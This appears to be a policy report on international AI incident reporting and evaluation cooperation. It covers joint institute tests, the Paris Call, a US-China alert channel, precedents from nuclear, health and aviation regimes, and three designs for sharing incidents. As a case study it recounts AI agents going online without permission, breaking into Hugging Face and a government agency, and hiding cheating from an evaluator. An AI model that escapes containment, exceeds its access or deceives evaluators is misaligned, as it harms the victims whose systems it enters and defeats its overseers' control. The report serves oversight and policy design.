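The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, when it met again in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. Canada's institute published a separate article on what evaluators should disclose. It favours disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards.

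This published work does not include an incident alert system, although the Seoul signatories had listed incident monitoring as a possible activity. Australia belongs to the network, but no public warning followed when an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency in June 2026. Members may have warned each other privately.

### Whether institutes get the same result from the same model

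A government can rely on a foreign institute's test only if its own institute would have found much the same thing. The network examined whether institutes' results would agree in its first joint test, in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. They chose easy, well-known benchmarks to study the testing process rather than the model.

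The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores, as percentages:

| Test | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after the teams checked their code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

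On the mathematics test, each team showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the differences to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. After they corrected for these, the model's error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means the test setup had caused more than half of the mistakes first attributed to the model.

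The reading test included some questions whose answers were not in the passage, to see whether the model would make something up. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team asked the model to reason first and spent longer refining its wording. The American team's score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's.

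Neither team had made a mistake. The British result is closer to what a user with a simple prompt would get, and the American result is closer to the best the model can do. A government worried about misuse needs the American result, because a determined criminal will also refine the prompt. But if a law set a threshold at a score of 80, the model would exceed it only in the American test.

The teams resolved the mathematics discrepancy only by exchanging code and transcripts, so a government that receives a foreign institute's score without them cannot tell whether its own tests would produce the same score. Sharing the code and transcripts was easy because anyone can download Llama and the questions were public. In a biological weapons test of an unreleased model, the transcripts would be the most sensitive part of the evidence.

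### The second and third joint tests

The second exercise, which the network published in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on the list, though it had supplied the only multilingual results in the first exercise. Its team tested Llama in 14 languages and found that the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The team gave the model worked examples only in English, which may have exaggerated the gap.

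This time the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language and kind of harm.

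The AI judge's unreliability matters to governments that lack the staff to read thousands of answers themselves. If the judge misses more unsafe answers in Telugu than in English, an automated test could make a model look safer in Telugu than it is. An institute without Telugu speakers couldn't detect the error, so pooling language skills is one of the clearest benefits the network offers. But because the exercise compared languages, it did not show whether two institutes testing the same model in the same language would agree.

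The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants, again without the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems of method, because agent testing was still new.

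Testing agents involves many more choices that testers can disagree about, such as which tools the agent may use and how many attempts it gets. Two institutes that choose differently can report different results for the same agent and both be accurate. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, independently of the others. An institute that allows one attempt will report a failure 70% of the time, while an institute that allows ten will report a success 97% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{10}$).

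The evidence on whether institutes get comparable results comes mainly from three teams testing one model on two benchmarks in 2024. It suggests that institutes can get comparable results if they agree on the purpose of a test and compare their code, but not reliably otherwise. The July 2026 guidance covers most of the causes of disagreement found in the first exercise, including scoring rules and the settings used to generate answers. A sensible next step would be for two institutes to follow the guidance separately on a new model and publish both scores before conferring.

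### Agreements between two governments

Two governments that trust each other can share more than a network of ten governments can. The UK and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, exchange staff and share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website, the UK's partnership with Canada also covers computing power for safety research.

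The British-American agreement has produced the most useful public results. In late 2024, Anthropic let the two institutes test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI did the same with o1. The institutes then published joint reports that showed what each had tried. In the first report, the US institute said that publicly known techniques usually got past the safeguards it tested.

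But such agreements depend on wider relations between the two countries. They signed a technology deal in September 2025 that named the two institutes as partners, but three months later the US government suspended work on the whole deal over trade disputes. British testers also got no exemption from the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models, despite the partnership.

In April 2024 the EU and the United States announced a dialogue between the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute to exchange scientific information. In November 2024 the Office signed an administrative arrangement with Singapore covering information exchange, joint testing, benchmarks and standards. This arrangement is not a treaty, and the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules still apply. Singapore's institute is based at a university and, like the British one, is not a regulator, so the arrangement is probably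 better suited to exchanging methods than confidential incident reports.

*AI Safety Institutes* identified this legal mismatch as an obstacle in 2024, along with the secrecy of much of the information and the institutes' unequal technical skills. Better agreements can help with the legal mismatch and the secrecy, but closing the skills gap takes money. An institute that cannot afford experienced engineers will have little to offer in exchange and may struggle to use what it receives.

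### Incident records and company reports

The OECD runs two public sources that any government can use without joining anything. One is its AI incident monitor, launched in 2023, which automatically searches news articles for cases in which AI caused or may have caused harm, and groups reports of the same event. It covers far more events than a small ministry could follow.

A monitor that relies on news reports can only find incidents that journalists have covered, so it could not have recorded the Australian hack before September. It also began with articles in English, so it could easily have missed an incident reported only by a local newspaper in another language. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it.

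In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, in effect a standard form for describing an AI incident. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory for anyone who uses the form, but governments do not have to use it, and filling it in does not send it to anybody. The form is useful because it makes different countries' records easier to compare. If Japan and Canada both record what harm occurred, who suffered it and what kind of system was involved, officials can look for patterns across both sets of records even if the two countries have different thresholds for a serious incident.

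Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 governments ask companies to report on themselves. In October 2023 they published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. One of them is to work towards sharing information about incidents with governments and other developers. The OECD opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

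Each report answers the same questions, such as how the company identifies risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Anyone can read the answers, so a government with no institute can see what a company says it does and hold the company to it. But the OECD does not check the answers, and the questions concern procedures more than results. Two companies could report that they test for biological risks even if one employs a team of virologists for months and the other runs a short automated quiz.

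These sources are more useful for learning about general practice than for warning of recent incidents. A ministry could use the company reports to write questions for a supplier, but it would not learn from them that the supplier's newest agent had escaped its test environment the week before.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to address the need for warnings on 9 November 2026, in a video meeting with about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers. It ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Canadian prime minister's office listed the signatories, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026):

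| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

They promised to develop early warning systems and share information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). They also agreed to work towards a common framework for testing advanced models, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard form. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

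US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their governments did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and wanted to make AI a priority of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The list of participants included no official EU representative, although EU law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

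Two signatories, Norway and Bahrain, would gain information they could not get from the institute network. They belong to neither the network nor the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the worst known incidents of the summer, have now promised to share information with them. How much they gain depends on details the signatories have yet to settle. The signatories agreed to set common standards for reporting incidents, which suggests they have none yet. If each company decides for itself what counts as serious, Norway may hear about a breach only when the company would have announced it anyway.

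The next serious incident at one of the ten companies will be the first test of the Call. The Call will have achieved something that the network's published work has not if the six governments learn of the incident before the press does.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, held no formal talks on AI risk in 2025. They had held talks under President Biden, after he met President Xi Jinping in California in 2023. American participants told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, complained that Beijing had put its foreign ministry in charge instead of technical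 experts. Both accounts come from the American side. In November 2024, the two governments did agree that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed on the incident channel and on AI talks in November. Keeping chip controls separate from the AI talks seems to have helped. Beijing objected when the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later and discussed AI.

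Before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That would be a considerable step for governments that see each other as AI rivals, but they have not published any methods they exchanged. The main result Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. The two governments can at least discuss military AI, which the UN Panel is not allowed to do.

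If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. A prompt message from Washington through the incident channel could prevent a dangerous response, provided that Washington knew about the intrusion and Beijing believed the message. Whether Washington knew would depend on the company, and OpenAI took 22 days to discover one of its own incidents that summer. Beijing would be more likely to believe the message if American officials could send evidence with it, such as the agent's logs.

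Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an "incident". According to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), their earlier talks concerned events serious enough to affect national security. A definition limited to such events would leave out most of the near misses from which testers could learn. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

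China's record with other crisis lines is discouraging. In Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling*, Doshi said that Chinese officials did not answer when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The two countries may be more likely to talk during an AI incident, because the one whose model caused it would have a strong interest in calling and the other would want to know what was happening.

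As of early December, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that the channel between them is working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a hotline between the West and China so that governments could warn each other and check information while the cause of an incident was still unclear. She also proposed that they report incidents and coordinate their safety assessments. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not give London incident reports or coordinated assessments.

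### What no channel reaches

The network, the Paris Call and the US-China channel together include 38 of the UN's 193 member states. The network covers 35, counting all 27 EU members. The Paris Call adds Bahrain and Norway, and the US-China channel adds China. The other 155 states, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, can read what the OECD and the institutes publish, but nobody has promised to warn them. Some may receive warnings privately, through intelligence services or from friendly governments.

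Evidence about Chinese models is also scarce. Other governments can download and test the open ones, but they have no known channel for getting the results of Chinese developers' internal tests.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Binding? | What the public gets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods, joint tests | No | Guidance and reports on three exercises | Incident alerts; China and India |
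| Two-country agreements | Mainly members of the network | Methods, staff, some results from unreleased models | Mostly statements of intent | Selected findings | States without a capable institute |
| OECD incident monitor | Open to all readers | News reports of incidents | No | All of it | Incidents that journalists have not discovered |
| G7 Hiroshima reports | 20 organisations in the first round | Companies' accounts of their precautions | No | All of it | Independent checks, most test results |
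| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies, four civil-society groups | Promised alerts and test results | No | Non-sensitive results, once the system exists | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| US-China channel | Two states | Promised alerts; possibly testing methods | No published treaty | Short official statements | Every other country |
| **None of these** | 155 UN members are in no network or alert scheme listed here | | | | Chinese developers' confidential results, near misses that companies keep to themselves, evidence on military AI |

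## What exchange with the UN and the EU could look like

Most UN members belong to no network or alert scheme for AI incidents. To bring them in, governments would have to agree on who must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who may read it, whether to remove names, who checks it, and what to publish. Diplomats have settled these points for reactor accidents, epidemics and air crashes.

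| Choice | Nuclear accidents (1986 convention) | Disease outbreaks (WHO rules of 2005) | Air accidents (ICAO rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state responsible for the facility | The state where the outbreak occurs | The state where the accident occurs |
| Trigger | A release of radiation that could matter for another state's safety | "Yes" to two of four questions, or one of a few listed diseases | An accident or serious incident |
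| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event | As quickly as possible |
| First readers | States that may be affected, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency | The WHO, which can inform other states | States linked to the aircraft, such as its country of manufacture |
| Names | The report identifies the facility | Patients stay anonymous | Final reports normally leave out people's names |
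| Who checks | Nobody has a right to inspect | The WHO can ask a state to verify outside reports | Investigators from the linked states may take part |
| What the public sees | Anything the state did not give in confidence | Mostly what the WHO decides to release | Normally the final report |

### When states had a duty to report

The Soviet government did not disclose the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl for nearly three days, by which time radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed. The convention has worked when the state concerned wanted it to, as when Japan alerted the IAEA to the trouble at Fukushima on the day of the 2011 tsunami.

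In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. In 2019, scientists from many countries concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia, though the Russian authorities denied this. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. Its neighbours had no right to inspect the plant, but they could measure the ruthenium and work out where the wind had carried it from. The victim of an attack by an AI agent may have no comparable way to trace it to a developer.

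Under the WHO's rules, a state must report an event if it answers yes to two of four questions, which include whether the event is unusual or unexpected and whether it could spread abroad. The WHO can also ask a state about rumours and press reports without waiting for the state to report. It did so at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when its staff learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked China for details the next day and got an answer on 3 January. But the WHO could not compel China to give a complete answer, and Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the sequence became public.

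States can suffer for reporting promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. The South African government complained that the bans punished it for good science. AI companies may fear something similar. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The suit is about OpenAI's safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Companies should not escape liability by disclosing an incident, but lawyers for the next company that has one may advise it to put as little as possible in writing.

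### How aviation handles blame and near misses

Under ICAO rules, the only purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with liability separately. The country that built the aircraft can send investigators, and any participating state can have its disagreement attached to the final report. In 2022, American investigators complained that Ethiopia had broken this rule by leaving their comments out of its report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. They published the comments themselves, which they could do only because they had seen the evidence.

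Near misses need a different reporting system because they leave no wreckage to prompt a report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost hit the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator had tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences.

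### Why Indonesia stopped sharing viruses

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia had supplied the virus for free and would probably get the vaccine only after richer countries did.

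Governments took four years to agree on a remedy, a 2011 framework under which companies that use the WHO's flu laboratories pay half of the network's running costs. Vaccine makers also sign contracts promising benefits in a pandemic, such as reserving part of their production for the WHO as a donation or at an affordable price. The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to COVID-19. When governments adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the equivalent terms to be negotiated later.

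An AI arrangement could run into the same dispute. When an AI agent attacks a government's systems, that government holds logs that would help the agent's developer and other governments. If it shares them and then learns of the next danger from the newspapers, it has little reason to share again. The exchange should offer something in return, such as early warnings, help with repairs, or access to the AI tools that companies use to find flaws in their own software. Poor countries with few incidents to report should get these too, or the arrangement would mainly reward countries that already have capable investigators.

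### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is a good test case for a new arrangement because journalists and investigators have established most of the dates. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) relies largely on people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI later confirmed in its technical report that it had not known about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

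| Date in 2026 | Who knew or told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face tells law enforcement and then the public, without knowing whose agent it was |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find clues in the company's logs |
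| About 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face speak about it for the first time |
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells the European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| By 23 July | Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has had a briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside groups publish theirs |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

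Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the warnings in May and June, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes what Hugging Face knew when it went to the authorities. The timing of the notice to the European Commission is less exact, because officials there said on 31 July only that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before their incidents became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

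It is not publicly known when the US government learned of the incident. A White House official confirmed to Reuters that Trump's tech adviser had been briefed on it (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). That same day, the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the incident to federal authorities. No public account describes any government warning another, or anyone alerting the UN before the news broke.

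OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to any American authority. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Because nobody was hurt, the break-in could count as one only if the model had deceived its developer, among other conditions. At the time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The UN Panel later found that they had tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator. This supports the paper's main criticism, that the laws make reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can establish.

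European law was clearer in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty to report already applied in July, although the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

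The record on other incidents is worse. Four outside researchers found that more than 3,000 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report on this but would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require a report. By 25 September, OpenAI had also notified dozens of other organisations, including public bodies, of potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its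 models, as MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports.

### Three designs

Governments could combine the seven choices in many ways, but most proposals resemble one of three designs. The table gives one plausible version of each.

| Choice | Public summaries for the UN Panel | Confidential exchange with a digest | Duty to notify all states |
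|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Regulators and institutes, voluntarily | Developers to an authority, which informs its partners | The developer's state and the victim's state |
| Trigger | An incident that an authority has examined | Harm and near misses | Grave incidents that could affect other countries |
| Deadline | Every three months | A few days | 24 hours |
| Who may read it | Everyone | Authorities with secrecy agreements | All UN members |
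| Names | Victims' names removed | Removed from the digest | Victims' names removed on request |
| Who checks | The Panel, as far as public evidence allows | The other authorities | Investigators from affected states |
| What the public sees | Everything | The digest | A short notice, then a final report |

#### Public summaries

Public summaries would suit countries that want safety evidence but have no institute, such as the group Zambia spoke for in Geneva. They would also partly address the complaint that the Panel relies too heavily on developers' own accounts. The UK institute's report on its Mythos 5 test shows that an authority can publish a frank summary within a week.

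The EU could start immediately by sharing information that is not confidential. Deciding what qualifies would be difficult, and Commission officials are cautious even without pressure from developers, as they showed when they refused to give a date for the wiki report.

This design fits the Panel's mandate best because the Panel already assesses published evidence. However, the Panel would have to set aside any summary about an army's AI system.

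Public summaries would have helped after the break-in, though they would not have stopped it and would have done little to speed up the news, since OpenAI went public within days of finding out. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their 91-page analysis did not cover the alert in June or the events of 19 July, when agents broke into part of OpenAI's own systems. A regulator could have chosen its own period. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security of its models. A published summary of what such an inquiry found would give the Panel a better source than the company's own account.

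The design doesn't require the American or Chinese government to cooperate, because developers from both countries must follow EU law if they offer their most powerful models in the EU. But the EU has less authority over models that nobody has put on its market, and according to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion. The EU would therefore have the least evidence about the models that may matter most. American and Chinese authorities could fill that gap by publishing their own summaries.

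#### Confidential exchange

Arnold and Llerena favour confidential exchange between the United States and its close allies. Under their proposal, companies would report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, and could send a simple notice first and the details later. Companies could also combine and anonymise reports on less serious events. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail.

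If a near miss triggered a report, the alert of 27 June could have reached an authority two weeks before the break-in. The report would have been due on 28 June under a 24-hour deadline, and on 2 July under the five-day deadline that the EU code sets for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

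This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the alert as reportable. Its on-call staff did not think the evaluation needed to stop, so they probably would not have called the event serious. A trigger based on an observable fact, such as an agent going online when it was supposed to be offline, would depend less on their judgement. The event would also have been reportable under the WHO's questions, because the behaviour was unexpected and could have affected people outside the company.

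The exchange could also have helped after the break-in. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose, and OpenAI did not know to check its own logs. If Hugging Face had alerted a shared centre on 13 July, the centre could have asked every large developer to search its records. OpenAI's staff found the clues two or three days after Hugging Face's public notice. If they had taken as long after a private alert, they would have known the agent was OpenAI's by 16 July, perhaps in time to prevent the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This is uncertain because Reuters could not establish what prompted the search, and OpenAI might have kept other tests running.

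The main obstacle in the EU is that the AI Act allows confidential information to be shared abroad only with regulators. Arnold and Llerena point to this rule as a route for sharing with the United States, but the British institute does not qualify, and its American counterpart, CAISI, may not either. The EU could amend the rule to include public testing bodies, or the United States and the UK could name a regulator to receive the reports. Some American states also have laws that restrict what they may pass on from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena criticise these laws and mention Illinois.

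The UN Panel should receive only the digest of incidents by type, cause and remedy, because no developer would want the Panel members who work for its competitors to read its incident reports. The digest would be compatible with the Panel's task of assessing evidence, but the Panel could not check the figures unless the authorities let an outside expert compare a sample with the original reports.

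#### A neutral centre

Governments that do not trust one another might trust a third party to receive the reports. Several existing plans come close. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats with operators of American infrastructure, but other governments would not see it as neutral. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but this arrangement does not include governments.

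*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause in development. A centre that only passes on warnings needs much less power, and more power would deter the companies that have to confide in it. NASA's scheme for reporting aviation incidents succeeded partly because NASA could not punish pilots.

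China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Zeng and colleagues present as a Chinese contribution to global governance, and has suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. The US would be unlikely to send sensitive reports there, as would China to the US Department of Homeland Security. Singapore looks more promising because it belongs to the institute network, has an information-sharing arrangement with the EU AI Office, and is on good terms with both countries.

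The EU, Canada, Japan and Singapore could begin a confidential exchange without the United States or China, using the reports that American companies must send to the EU. They would miss whatever those companies tell only the US government. They would also know very little about incidents inside Chinese laboratories, although the Chinese government probably has some reports. China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The exchange would most need the United States and China to let their authorities take part, at least by sending anonymous reports through the centre.

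#### A duty to notify every state

A duty to notify all states would benefit small countries most, because they would no longer depend on powerful allies. Chinese officials have used similar language. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published that July, calls for countries to share information about threats. Neither text says that China would tell other countries about an accident in one of its own laboratories.

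The duty would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. It is doubtful that the break-in was serious enough to trigger it, since it caused no known injuries and only limited financial damage. Even if it had qualified, the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI found the clues on 18 or 19 July. The company would then have had 24 hours to tell the US government, which would have had another 24 hours to tell other states. Those states would have heard on 20 or 21 July, at most a day before they could read about it in the news.

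The duty would be more useful when nobody discloses an incident publicly. Others could have checked their own systems sooner if Australia, as the victim's state, had been required to notify them once it knew of the June intrusion into one of its agencies.

Near misses should stay out of this design. If companies reported 200 a year and four preceded real harm, an official would open about four notices a week and find one that mattered every three months. A ministry with one person working on AI would soon stop reading the notices, so near misses are better sent to the confidential exchange, which has specialist staff.

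This design is the most legally demanding for the EU. The Commission would need authorisation from the member states' governments to negotiate a treaty, and the European Parliament would normally have to consent. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so countries such as France and Germany would have to join separately and decide what to disclose about their intelligence services. But international agreements that bind the EU take precedence over ordinary EU laws, so a treaty could authorise the AI Office to send confidential reports to a UN body, which the AI Act does not clearly allow. Joining could take a long time. Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, did not join the 1986 convention until 2006.

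The UN Panel would be the wrong recipient for the alerts, because its 40 members work part-time and cannot answer emergency calls at night. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, Guterres described the Panel as a bridge between research and policymaking, and it could study the final reports. The IAEA keeps a permanent emergency centre to receive alerts, and an AI treaty would need something similar. A treaty could also cover military AI, which the Panel is not allowed to do, or it could leave notification of weapons accidents voluntary, like the nuclear convention.

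This design depends most on the United States and China, because the state responsible for the developer has to send the notice. Their agreement in September on a channel for incidents gives some hope. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) shows that the White House and the Chinese State Council published almost identical sentences about it, except that the Americans wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese wrote "AI". If the two governments can agree on such a short text, they might also accept a short treaty, though the Trump administration would have to drop its objection to making such agreements through the UN.

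Without the two powers, other states could still promise to tell everyone when they are the victims. They could also put pressure on companies directly. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. A large market such as the EU could likewise make incident notices a condition of sale. American developers selling there would then have to warn the EU regardless of what the United States had signed, and the EU could pass on what its law allows.

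### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on member states to develop, "within the next year", a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By the close of the summit, he was asking for less. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he told reporters the call was for states to "begin discussions", which a government could do by holding a meeting.

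Guterres suggested common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as first steps (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). He did not include incident notices, although an overseer would need to know what had gone wrong. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. There seems to be some demand for it, as Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, three times the number of states listed two weeks earlier.

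A year may be enough. Governments adopted the nuclear convention five months after Chernobyl, but they took about two years after the SARS epidemic to revise the WHO's rules and four to settle the dispute over virus samples. They agreed on the convention quickly partly because it required little of them. It created no inspectors and cost almost nothing, and fallout had already landed on many of the countries negotiating it. A duty to report grave AI incidents could be just as narrow. Common standards and independent oversight would raise the questions of money, sovereignty and access that slowed the health negotiations. Governments that want a result by November 2027 should therefore propose the notification duty as a separate text, and the Global Dialogue in May would be a good place to start.
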